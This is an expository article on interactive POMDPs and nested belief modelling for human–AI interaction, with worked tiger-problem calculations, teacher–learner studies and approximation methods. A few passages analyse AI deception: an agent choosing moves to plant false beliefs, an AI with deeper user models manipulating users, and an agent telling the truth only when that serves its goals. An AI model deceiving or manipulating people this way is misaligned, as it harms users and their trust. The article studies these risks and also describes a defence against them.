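# Interactive POMDPs for people and AI systems acting together, and the simpler models of a teacher and a learner

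## What must an AI keep track of when it acts with a person?

An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (interactive POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that plans while unsure about both the state of the world and what another agent in the same world believes and wants. If the planner is an AI system and the other agent is a person, the model can represent almost any encounter between them, but this breadth makes it very hard to solve. Researchers therefore also use smaller models, in which one party is a teacher who knows something and the other is a learner who has to find it out. All of these models build on an older model of a single agent acting alone.

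### What each side cannot see

In one game, a search assistant has to find a word that a person has in mind. It shows one word at a time and asks whether it is relevant to the target, and the person replies yes or no. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) used this game to test a system that learns from people who choose their answers with a purpose.

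The assistant cannot see:

- the target word;
- how the person judges relevance (whether "harbour" counts as relevant to "sailor", say);
- whether a particular answer was a slip;
- what the person expects the assistant to do with the answer.

The person knows the target, but cannot see:

- how the assistant currently ranks the candidate words;
- which word it will ask about next;
- how it turns an answer into the next question.

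Most of the difficulty comes from what the person expects the assistant to do. Suppose the target is "violin" and the assistant asks about "hammer". The literal answer is no, but the person might well say yes if they think a yes will lead the assistant to other wooden things and a no will lead it to animals or countries. The assistant can only interpret that yes correctly if it has some idea of what the person believes about the assistant.

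Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and goals to others a theory of mind. Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, argue that interactive systems need a computational version of it, because current systems treat users as sources of data and assume that users treat the system as a tool. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions* (2026) moves the testing of language models from fixed questions to conversations of many turns, where a model has to track and use its partner's hidden mental state. These conversations have no single right answer, so the measures include whether the person reached the goal and was satisfied.

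### One agent acting alone

The simplest model leaves the person out and lets the agent see everything. It is the Markov decision process (MDP), to which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give four parts:

- S, a set of states of the world;
- A, a set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the transition function: the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s;
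- R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect at once for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, either over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, or over an endless run. In the endless case, a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite. A solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

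In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see the state directly. The model adds a set of observations, Ω, and a function, O(s′, a, o), that gives the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. In the word game, the state is the target word, the action is the question, and the observation is the answer.

Since the agent no longer knows the state, it keeps a belief b, which is a probability for every state. After taking action a and receiving observation o it computes a new belief b′:

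b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of state s′ after the action, before the agent takes its observation into account. The factor O raises or lowers that probability according to how well s′ explains the observation. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The value of a belief is the most reward the agent can expect from that point on:

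V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

For each action, the agent averages the immediate reward over the states it thinks possible. It then adds the discounted value of the belief it will hold afterwards, averaged over what it might observe. It picks the action with the highest total.

Two properties of this model matter for acting with people. First, the belief is a sufficient statistic: it holds everything from the past that bears on the present state. An assistant with a correct belief over target words could discard the transcript of questions and answers without losing any information about the target word. Second, the model has no separate category for actions that gather information, since, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, nearly every action both changes the world and gives the agent information. The agent therefore weighs asking a question against its other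 possible actions on the same scale of reward.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. The agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen for the tiger's growl, losing 1 point each time, and hears it from the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game again places the tiger at random.

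Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is worth 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100. At b = 0.5 this comes to −45, so listening, which is worth −1, is much better than guessing. The two options are worth the same when 110b − 100 = −1, which gives b = 0.9. An agent with one step left should therefore open the right-hand door only if it is more than 90% sure that the tiger is on the left. By symmetry, it should open the left-hand door only if b is below 0.1.

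Starting from 0.5, one growl from the left gives

b = (0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

which is not enough. A second growl from the left gives

b = (0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.970

and opening the right-hand door is now worth about 6.7. A growl from the right would have cancelled the first one exactly and brought the belief back to 0.5. Only the difference between the two counts matters, and the best long-run policy has the same simple form: keep listening until one side leads by two growls. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the accuracy of listening to 65%, the best policy needed more memory.

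The best action also depends on how many steps are left. With exactly two left, the agent does best to listen first and then decide whether to open a door. Opening a door first would move the tiger at random, and the agent would have no idea where it was for the last step.

### What goes wrong when the other agent is just noise

In a two-agent version of the problem, a second agent also listens and sometimes opens one of the same doors, which makes the tiger move. A POMDP has no separate component for another agent, so the second agent's behaviour can only go into the transition function, as if doors sometimes opened by themselves.

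Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, calculated the loss this causes. They assumed that at every step each of the two doors opens with probability 0.1 and neither opens with probability 0.8. If the first agent has no idea what the second one believes, it can treat every belief between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A second agent with one step left opens a door only when its belief is below 0.1 or above 0.9, so each door gets a probability of 0.1.

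With these numbers, the tiger has a 20% chance of moving at each step, so older growls are weaker evidence of where it is now. The belief update gives the following results.

| Growls from the left in a row | Belief that the tiger is on the left, alone | Same belief, with noise | Value of opening the right-hand door, alone | Same value, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
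| 2 | 0.970 | 0.953 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.973 | 9.4 | 7.0 |

When the agent is alone, it can become arbitrarily certain by listening longer, but with the noise, its belief never rises above about 0.977, no matter how many growls come from the same side.

Some of this loss is real, because a second agent who can move the tiger makes the game harder. The rest comes from representing that agent crudely. Fixed noise leaves out the fact that the second agent listens when it is unsure and opens a door when it is confident, so the first agent cannot use the second agent's beliefs to predict what it will do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared fixed noise with a model that tracks those beliefs, in a three-step game where the first agent has listened once and heard a growl from the left but no door opening. With two steps left, the richer model gives the second agent a 96.6% chance of listening,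 a 0.9% chance of opening the left-hand door and a 2.5% chance of opening the right-hand one. The noise model still gives 80%, 10% and 10%, which puts the risk of a moved tiger at 20% instead of about 3.4%. Part of the improvement comes from tracking the second agent's beliefs, and part from knowing how many steps that agent has left.

The noise model also prevents the agent from learning about its partner. The transition function is fixed, so after a hundred rounds with a cautious partner, the agent still expects the same 20%.

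This matters more in longer interactions. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found no difference in value between the models at a horizon of one step, but the richer model had an advantage at two steps and a larger one at three. If an assistant asks a stranger a single question, a fixed error rate may be a good enough model of the person. If it asks twenty questions in a row, that model is riskier, because the assistant will mistake a person who is steering the search for one who makes many mistakes.

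### Planning for everyone, or for one agent

We can model the second agent properly in two ways. We can take an outside view and plan for all the agents at once, or we can plan for only the first agent and treat the second as part of what the first agent is uncertain about.

The decentralized POMDP takes the outside view of agents with a common goal. Each agent has its own actions and observations, but they all share one reward function. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, give the example of robots that clear trash from an office. One robot can carry a small can, but a large can takes more than one. Each robot can observe its own battery level and what is nearby, but constant radio contact would overload the network. A solution is a set of policies, one per robot, with which the robots together remove as much trash as possible. The planner can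 compute these policies centrally beforehand, but each robot then chooses its actions using only its own observations.

If each agent has its own reward function, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. This covers rivals as well as partners, and a shared reward is a special case. In *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein combine dynamic programming for POMDPs with a step from game theory that repeatedly discards strategies that never do better than some alternative. When the agents have the same reward function, the algorithm can find an optimal solution.

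When the agents have separate payoffs, it is less clear what counts as a solution. The traditional answer is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give two objections to using this to control an agent. A game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium doesn't specify what to do if the other agent departs from it. In their interactive POMDP, the agent instead uses everything it knows to predict what the other will do, then picks its own best response. The drawback is that it has to maintain models of the other agent and keep revising them.

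The inside view is the more natural starting point for an AI system working with a person, because a designer can program the machine's half of a joint plan but not the person's. The outside view is still useful for working out the best result the pair could reach if both played their parts perfectly.

### Working out a goal from actions

Predicting what a person will do requires knowing their goals, which an AI system usually has to infer from their behaviour alone. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and produces actions.

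Çelikok and colleagues stress that one cannot definitively infer what a person wants from their actions without also specifying how the person plans. Somebody who walks past a café may not want coffee, or may want it but believe that the café is shut. In the extreme case, a person who always picks the best action for one goal behaves exactly like a person who always picks the worst action for the opposite goal. Observation alone cannot distinguish the two, so one has to make some assumption about the person's competence.

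A common assumption is the softmax choice rule, which says that people usually choose well, but not always, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Write θ for the reward parameter, the unknown quantity that fixes the person's goal, and Q(a; θ) for the long-run value of action a to a person with that goal. In the form that Peltola and colleagues use, the probability of action a is

P(a | θ) = exp(β Q(a; θ)) ÷ Σₐ′ exp(β Q(a′; θ))

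where the sum runs over all the actions open to the person. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best one.

For example, the word game might have two candidates left, "ship" and "camel", each with probability 0.5, when the assistant asks about "harbour". For someone thinking of "ship", a yes is worth 1 and a no is worth 0. For someone thinking of "camel", the values are reversed. With β = 1, someone thinking of "ship" says yes with probability e ÷ (e + 1), about 0.73, and someone thinking of "camel" says yes with probability 0.27. If the answer is yes, the assistant's belief in "ship" rises to 0.73. With β = 3 the same answer would raise it to 0.95, and with β = 0 it would stay at 0.5.

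The person's answer is evidence, like the tiger's growl. With β at about 1.73, one yes is as informative as one growl at 85% accuracy. But the growl's reliability is a property of the agent's hearing, whereas β is an assumption about the person. An assistant that sets β too high will treat a careless yes as near proof, and one that sets it too low will keep asking long after the person has made the answer plain. The assistant cannot work out β from behaviour alone, because β and Q appear only as a product, so someone who cares twice as much but has half the β would give each answer with the same probability.

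The rule also leaves open what goes into Q, and this depends on how much thinking the system credits the person with. Çelikok and colleagues sort models of users into four levels:

1. The designer fixes the user's behaviour in advance, and the system learns nothing about the individual.
2. The system learns a profile of the user's interests from the interaction, but treats the user as passive. Most recommendation systems work this way.
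3. The user plans, but takes the system to be something that does not change.
4. The user plans and knows that the system adapts to what he or she does.

They place most existing user models at the first two levels. The person who said yes to "hammer" to steer the search belongs at the fourth level, where the assistant's model of the person has to include a model of the assistant.

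## What is an interactive POMDP, and what can it represent?

An interactive POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the hidden state, so the planner holds beliefs about both the world and the other agent. Below, i is the agent that plans and j is the other agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi defined the model for agents of any kind, but in most of the examples with people, i is an AI system and j is a person.

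### The definition

An interactive POMDP for agent i has six parts:

- ISᵢ, the set of interactive states, each of which is a pair (s, mⱼ) made of a physical state s and a model mⱼ of agent j;
- A, the set of joint actions, each of which is a pair (aᵢ, aⱼ);
- T(s, aᵢ, aⱼ, s′), the probability that the physical state goes from s to s′ when i does aᵢ and j does aⱼ;
- Ωᵢ, the set of observations that i can make;
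- Oᵢ(s′, aᵢ, aⱼ, oᵢ), the probability that i observes oᵢ when the joint action has led to s′;
- Rᵢ(s, mⱼ, aᵢ, aⱼ), the reward to i.

An interactive POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the hidden state of a POMDP, and what happens depends on both agents' actions. Agent i's belief assigns a probability to every pair of a world state and a model of the other agent. In the word game, one such pair might be that the target is "violin" and that the person expects the assistant to turn to animals after a "no".

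Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow the reward to depend on mⱼ as well as on s, although they expect that usually only the physical state will matter. The designer of a tutoring system, for example, could reward it when the student comes to hold a true belief. Rewarding beliefs is also risky, because a system that is rewarded when a person thinks well of it has a reason to mislead them.

### What goes into a model of the other agent

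In its most general form, a model of j consists of j's observations so far, any computable function that turns those observations into probabilities for j's next action, and a description of how the environment supplies j with observations. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi divide these models into two classes.

Subintentional models predict j's actions without ascribing beliefs or goals to j. They include:

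- the no-information model, in which every action is equally likely;
- fictitious play, in which j picks actions with fixed frequencies that i doesn't know and has to estimate;
- finite state controllers, which are small machines that switch between a few internal states as observations come in. A user who answers five questions carefully and then clicks yes to everything would fit one of these.

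Intentional models attribute beliefs and preferences to j and assume that j chooses well given them. The review *Recursively modeling other agents for decision making* (2020) connects this approach to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent.

An intentional model of j is called j's type, a term from game theory. It consists of j's current belief and j's frame, which contains everything else that determines j's choices: the available actions, the possible observations, the transition and observation functions, the reward function and the optimality criterion (for example, whether j plans for three steps or indefinitely with a discount factor). The belief changes with every observation, but the frame stays the same throughout the interaction. In the tiger problem, j's belief is the probability that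 the tiger is on the left, and j's frame includes how well j hears and what j gains or loses by opening each door.

Separating beliefs about the state from the frame helps when modeling people, because a person can act oddly on account of either. Somebody who turns a thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm a room faster may know how cold the room is. In that case their belief about the present state is correct, but their frame contains a wrong transition function, so telling them the temperature won't change what they do.

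A person's behaviour also depends on their memory and how fast they think. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi mention that a fuller type could include both, which would make predictions more accurate and the model more complicated.

### Two assumptions about autonomy

If a model of j is part of the state, then i's actions could in principle change it directly, just as they change the position of a door. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi exclude this with two assumptions:

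- **Model non-manipulability:** an agent's actions do not directly change another agent's model.
- **Model non-observability:** an agent cannot directly observe another agent's model.

With these assumptions, the functions T and Oᵢ need to cover only physical states and actions. Agent i can still teach, persuade or lie to j, but it can change j's beliefs only by doing something that j can observe.

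Both assumptions are natural when an AI system models a person. *NestRL* (2026), which describes a method for training robots to work with people, explicitly assumes that the robot cannot see the person's internal model or beliefs, so the robot has to work out which conventions the person follows and how the person is adapting to it.

In the other direction, they hold for an ordinary user but not for a developer, who can inspect a system's internal values and retrain it. Partial openness is easier to model. If the assistant shows its current ranking of words on a screen, the modeller can include the screen in the physical state, and the person observes it like the rest of that state.

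### Updating a belief about a belief

After i has done aᵢ and observed oᵢ, it needs a new probability for every pair of a physical state and a model of j. When the model is intentional, the update is

b′(s′, mⱼ′) ∝ Σ b(s, mⱼ) Σ Pr(aⱼ | mⱼ) T(s, aᵢ, aⱼ, s′) Oᵢ(s′, aᵢ, aⱼ, oᵢ) Σ Oⱼ(s′, aᵢ, aⱼ, oⱼ) τ(bⱼ, aⱼ, oⱼ, bⱼ′)

The sign ∝ means that i finally divides all the results by their total, so that they add up to 1. The outer sum runs over the earlier pairs in which j had the same frame, the middle one over j's possible actions, and the inner one over j's possible observations. The calculation has four steps:

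1. **Predict what j does.** For each model, i solves j's planning problem and finds j's best action. Pr(aⱼ | mⱼ) divides the probability equally between the best actions if there are several and gives zero to all the others.
2. **Predict how the world changes.** For each possible action of j, T gives the probability of each new physical state.
3. **Predict what j observes and how j revises its belief.** Oⱼ gives the probability of each observation. The term τ is 1 if an agent with belief bⱼ would arrive at bⱼ′ after doing aⱼ and observing oⱼ, and 0 otherwise.
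4. **Correct for i's own observation.** Oᵢ gives more weight to the cases that explain well what i has just observed.

A single-agent POMDP needs only the second and fourth steps. For a subintentional model, the first step is to read the action probabilities directly from the model, and the third is to add the new observation to j's history.

In an interactive POMDP, agent i does not have to observe j's actions and can instead infer them from their effects. Stochastic games often assume that all agents observe each other's actions.

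The first step assumes that j never makes a mistake. If i sees j take an action that is not optimal under the correct model, the update gives that model zero probability, and no later evidence can raise it. The softmax choice rule avoids this by giving every action a nonzero probability. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, use the softmax rule for all the agents in their interactive POMDPs.

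After updating its belief, i chooses an action as an agent acting alone would, except that it also averages over the actions it expects from j.

### Building the levels from the bottom

The third step raises a problem. If j also has a model of i, then working out how j revises its belief means working out how j thinks i revises its belief, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define a finitely nested version, which starts with an agent that has no model of anyone:

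- **Level 0:** the agent's belief covers only physical states. It treats the other agent's actions as noise, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP.
- **Level 1:** the belief covers physical states and the other agent's level-0 models.
- **Level 2:** the belief covers physical states and the other agent's models up to level 1.

Higher levels follow the same pattern, and agents at level 1 and above can also consider subintentional models. Since each agent only considers models below its own level, the chain of updates always ends.

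In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2009), Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz illustrate these beliefs with the tiger. A level-0 belief is a single probability, such as 0.7 that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief is a pair of curves, one for each location of the tiger, that show how likely i thinks each possible belief of j is. In one of their examples, i has no idea where the tiger is but thinks that j probably knows. So i expects j's probability for "left" to be high if the tiger is on the left and low if it is on the right.

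The search assistant doesn't know the target word but is sure that the person does. Anyone who learns from a teacher is in the same position. A level-0 assistant cannot represent this situation because it has no beliefs about what anyone else knows.

In teaching, however, level 1 adds little on its own. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, observe that if the teacher always knows the rule they are teaching, a learner gains nothing from a separate belief about what the teacher thinks the rule is. The learner lacks information about what the teacher thinks the learner knows, which first appears at level 2. The example of the person who says yes to "hammer" also calls for level 2.

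Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz point out that treating an interactive POMDP as one large POMDP whose states include models of j is not straightforward. The transition function of that POMDP would have to describe how j's nested beliefs change, and defining it would require first solving j's own planning problem.

### What carries over from the single-agent model

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that finitely nested interactive POMDPs keep three useful properties of POMDPs.

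The belief is still a sufficient statistic, although it now covers interactive states.

Value iteration also still converges. This is the standard method of computing the best values with one step left, then with two, and so on. Each round reduces the error by a factor of at least γ, and the number of rounds needed to bring it down to ε is

N = log(R_max ÷ (ε(1 − γ))) ÷ log(1 ÷ γ)

rounded up, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With rewards of up to 100, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted error of 0.1, this comes to 88 rounds. The nesting level doesn't appear in the formula, although it has a large effect on how much work each round takes.

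Finally, the value function is piecewise linear and convex. In the single-agent tiger problem with one step left, plotting the value of each action against the belief gives three straight lines. The agent takes the action with the highest value at its current belief, so the value function follows the highest line, which slopes down, runs flat and then slopes up. With more steps there are more lines, one for each plan worth considering, and with another agent the lines become flat surfaces in more dimensions. A program can therefore store a set of plans instead of a separate value for each of infinitely many beliefs.

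### The tiger problem with two agents

In the two-agent version, the tiger's position is reset at random whenever either agent opens a door. The agents can also hear doors creak. If i is listening when j opens the right-hand door, i hears a creak from the right with probability 0.9, one from the left with probability 0.05 and silence with probability 0.05. If j listens too, i hears silence with probability 0.9 and each creak with probability 0.05.

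Agent i is at level 1 and j is at level 0. Agent i knows j's frame, so it is unsure only about the tiger's location and j's belief.

Suppose agent i has no idea where the tiger is and knows that agent j has no idea either. Agent i listens. To predict what j does, i solves j's planning problem for a belief of 0.5 and finds that j will certainly listen, so the tiger stays where it is. Agent j will hear a growl from one side or the other, which will move its belief to 0.85 or 0.15.

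This leaves four joint cases. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.5, and if it is, j hears it there with probability 0.85, so the case where both happen has a weight of 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. Then i hears a growl from the left and no creak. It multiplies the weights of the two cases with the tiger on the left by 0.85 and the other two by 0.15, and divides each result by the total, 0.5.

| Tiger | Growl that j hears | j's belief that the tiger is on the left | Weight before i's growl | Weight after i's growl |
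|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | Right | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | Left | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The silence makes no difference here. Since i already knew that j would listen, silence is equally likely in all four cases.

The two cases with the tiger on the left add up to 0.85, the same as for an agent on its own. The two cases in which j heard a growl from the left add up to 0.745, so i has also learned that there is about a three-in-four chance that j, like i, now thinks the tiger is probably on the left.

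This becomes more useful in the next round. Let the game last three steps, and suppose that in the second step i listens again and once more hears a growl from the left and no creak. Agent j listens too, because a belief of 0.85 or 0.15 is not strong enough for it to open a door. The same calculation now gives i the following prediction for the last step:

- With probability 0.70, j has heard two growls from the left and will open the right-hand door.
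- With probability 0.04, j has heard two growls from the right and will open the left-hand door.
- With probability 0.26, j has heard one from each side and will listen again.

The fixed-noise model would still give each door a probability of 0.1. In this game the better prediction comes too late to help i, because j's choice affects i only through where the tiger goes next. The prediction would be very useful if the agents' payoffs depended on whether they opened the same door.

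In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's three-step comparison, i starts out knowing nothing about what j believes and comes to predict that j will listen with probability 0.966, while the noise model gives 0.8. So the noise model makes j look too active in this example and far too passive in the one above, and no single noise level would be right for both.

In a two-step game, i does better than it would with the noise model only because it knows how many steps j has left. Tracking j's beliefs starts to help when the game has three steps.

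The choice of model also changes what i does. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi find that, with three steps left, i should open a door immediately only if it is more than 97.1% sure where the tiger is. With the noise model, the threshold is 95.5%. If i expects j to open doors at random, it has more reason to hurry, because the tiger may move while i waits.

Creaks give i evidence about j's actions, which i cannot see. Suppose i gives j a 10% chance of opening each door and then hears a creak from the right. The probability that j has opened the right-hand door rises to 0.67, with 0.04 for the left-hand door and 0.30 for listening. The tiger has then probably moved, so i's earlier growls are of little use. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe a case in which i starts out fairly sure of the tiger's location, hears a creak, and later opens the door it had wanted to avoid. The creak suggests that j has just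 reset the game and will not open another door for the next two steps, so two new growls from the same side are enough for i to choose a door.

### What it can represent when the other agent is a person

**False beliefs about the AI.** A person's model of the AI can be wrong, and the AI can have a belief about what the person has got wrong. Callaghan and colleagues built a learner that does this in a card-sorting game. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, and a person teaches the learner a hidden rule by sorting cards into two bins. Under one rule, red cards go in the first bin, blue cards go in the second and green cards can go in either. After each card, the learner makes a statement about what it currently believes.

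Callaghan and colleagues expected two habits to mislead teachers. Someone teaching a rule about red and blue tends to keep showing red and blue cards and neglect the cards that would rule out other explanations. Teachers also expect the learner to talk about the rule they have in mind. The learner considers several models of the teacher, with and without these habits, and shifts its belief towards those that predict the teacher's choice of cards. When what it knows differs from what the teacher probably thinks it knows, it tells the teacher. For instance, it may say that the teacher seems to be teaching a rule about shape but that fill is still possible.

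In an experiment, 30 people each taught three learners, only one of which had a model of the teacher. All three could make two statements at a time. After two-statement feedback, people chose more informative cards for the learner that modelled them, and they rated its feedback as more useful. But they were no more confident in it and took about as long to teach it. Many said they couldn't tell the learners apart.

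Callaghan and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the task. They used the interactive POMDP only to track beliefs and did not solve it, so the learner chose its statements by a separate rule. The experiment is therefore some evidence that representing a person's false beliefs helps, but it doesn't test planning with those beliefs.

**Differing goals.** Each agent has its own reward function, so the two agents need not be partners. Agent i can be unsure about j's reward function because that function is part of j's frame. For example, an AI system might assign a 90% chance that a user wants a correct answer and a 10% chance that the user wants to trick it into revealing private data. It updates these probabilities after each message from the user.

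**Deception.** If i can predict how j will revise its beliefs, i can also choose actions that lead j to a false belief. Alon and colleagues study this in two repeated games. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In a zero-sum game, only one player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the other tries to infer it from that player's moves. If the informed player anticipates this, it can choose moves that suggest the wrong table.

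The nesting levels can leave an agent defenceless against deception. An agent considers only models below its own level, so it cannot consider that a deceiver might reason one level deeper than it does. It will explain the deceiver's behaviour in some innocent way and may become more and more confident in that explanation.

Alon and colleagues give the weaker agent a defence against manipulation. It compares the behaviour it sees with what its models predicted, and if the two don't match, it stops relying on its models and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing offers even when that lowers its own payoff. This makes manipulation less rewarding, and in both games it reduced exploitation and made the outcomes more equal. They also warn that the check can be too sensitive, so that an agent sees deception where there is none.

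Either the person or the AI system can reason more deeply about the other. An AI system that models its users in more depth than they model it can manipulate them, and whether it does depends on its reward function.

**Hidden actions.** An AI system working with people often sees only the signs of an action, like the creaking doors. For example, if it shares a document with a colleague, it may find a paragraph missing in the morning. It can use its models of the people with access to work out who probably deleted the paragraph, and why.

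The original interactive POMDP has no separate category for messages. Gmytrasiewicz's *How to Do Things with Words* (2020) adds them as a type of action, which the agent plans like any other. A message is valuable only for its effects on the beliefs of the listener and the speaker. The speaker's beliefs change too because, after telling you something, I have reason to think that you know it. The agent will therefore tell the truth only if that serves its goals.

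### Best response or equilibrium

A robot and a person walking towards each other in a corridor illustrate Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's two objections to the Nash equilibrium. They can pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but otherwise they block each other. This game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or each tosses a coin. The robot can't choose a side from these equilibria alone. If it settles on "both keep left" and the person steps to the right, that equilibrium no longer applies. With an interactive POMDP, the robot might start with a 60% belief that the person will keep left, because most people in the building do, and revise this belief as it watches the person walk.

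An interactive POMDP doesn't guarantee that the two agents' predictions about each other are compatible. Each agent's policy is a best response to what it expects the other to do, whereas in an equilibrium it is a best response to what the other actually does. If the robot expects the person to keep left while the person expects the robot to keep right, both will act sensibly on their predictions and block each other. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open whether such agents would settle into an equilibrium, and if so, which one.

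An agent using an interactive POMDP has to keep its models of the other agent up to date, and there are also limits on what it can compute. If the agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs are nested without limit, the agent can only approximate its own beliefs and its best action. It can compute both if the nesting is limited, but then it may fail to predict a partner who reasons more deeply.

Adding levels doesn't remove this last problem. To be optimal against everyone, i would need a model of j that included j's model of i, which would have to include the model of j that i was trying to build. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, where self-reference limits what one can prove or compute.

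They also leave open how i should choose its initial probabilities for the different models of j. This matters a lot when j is a person, because the update can only redistribute probability among the models i started with. If none of them describes how the person thinks, i will come to believe in whichever one best predicts the person's behaviour.

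## Why is the general model hard to use, and how far do approximations get?

The two-agent tiger problem has only two physical states and three actions, yet planning more than a few steps ahead takes a lot of computing. In an interactive POMDP, models contain other models, the other agent could hold any of infinitely many beliefs, and the number of possible futures grows with every step. Researchers have found partial remedies for all three problems. But even with faster computers and better algorithms, someone still has to supply the models of the other agent.

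### Models inside models

An agent can only approximate infinitely nested beliefs, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a finite level. Even then, the number of models grows quickly.

Suppose agent i reasons at level 2 and considers 10 level-1 models of agent j, each containing 10 level-0 models of i. To predict what j will do, i has to solve 10 × 10 = 100 level-0 POMDPs and then 10 level-1 problems. Its own problem brings the total to 111. With M models at each level and l levels, the number of POMDPs is on the order of M^l. Reasoning at level 3 would require solving 1,111 problems, and level 5 would require 111,111, which would take about 31 hours at one second each.

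Each of these problems can be hard on its own. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that solving a finitely nested interactive POMDP is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon and undecidable for an infinite one.

- **PSPACE** is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class. Nobody knows a method for such problems whose running time also stays below a fixed power of their size.
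- **Undecidable** means that no program can always stop with the correct answer. A typical question here is whether any policy earns more than a given amount. With a discount factor, value iteration can still get as close as one likes to the best value, so the result rules out a general method for exact answers but not good approximations.

Both results already hold for a single agent in a POMDP. A second agent adds many more problems of the same kind, but they are no harder in principle as long as the number of models is limited. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz point out that the decentralized POMDP, which plans for a whole team from the outside, is NEXP-complete, which is a harder class. Planning from one agent's point of view seems easier partly because it takes the list of models as given.

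### Too many possible beliefs

Ten models are rarely enough. Even if i knows everything about j except j's belief about the tiger, that belief could be any number between 0 and 1, and each number gives a different model.

Even writing down a level-2 belief is hard. A level-1 belief in the tiger problem is a pair of curves, so a level-2 belief has to assign probabilities to curves. Since a curve can have any shape, no fixed number of parameters can describe them all. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz conclude that beliefs at level 2 and above are computable only if one restricts the shapes. In their level-2 tests, agent i considers just two possible level-1 beliefs of agent j and thinks them equally likely.

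Their remedy for the size of the belief space is the interactive particle filter. An ordinary particle filter represents a belief by a set of samples, called particles, each of which is one guess at the state. If 850 out of 1,000 particles have the tiger on the left, the belief is 0.85. In the interactive version, each particle is a guess at the whole interactive state, so it includes a model of j with a belief of its own. After i has acted and observed something, the filter updates its N particles in five steps:

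1. **Predict j's action.** For each particle, solve j's planning problem and choose one of j's best actions at random.
2. **Move the world.** Draw a new physical state from the transition function, given both agents' actions.
3. **Update j's belief.** Make a copy of the particle for each observation that j could have made, and revise j's belief in each copy to match.
4. **Weight the copies.** Multiply the probability of j's observation by the probability of what i actually observed.
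5. **Resample.** Draw N particles from the copies, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

At level 1, the third step uses the exact single-agent update. At higher levels, j's belief is a set of particles, so the filter has to run again to update each such belief.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz illustrate this with two particles, one with the tiger on the left and one with it on the right. In both, j's belief is 0.5, so j listens. Since j can hear a growl from either side, the two particles become four. When i hears a growl from the left and no creak, the particle in which the tiger is on the left and j also heard a growl from the left gets a weight of 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.65. Dividing each weight by the total gives 0.7225, 0.1275, 0.0225 and 0.1275, the same as in the full calculation in the previous section.

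The error comes from resampling. If the filter draws only two particles from these four, there is a 72% chance that both have the tiger on the left. The filter would then assign zero probability to the tiger being on the right, and no number of growls could change that until somebody opened a door. With 100 particles, the filter practically never loses every particle with the tiger on the right after one growl, but there is still a 10% chance that it loses the rarest case, in which the tiger is on the right and j heard it on the left.

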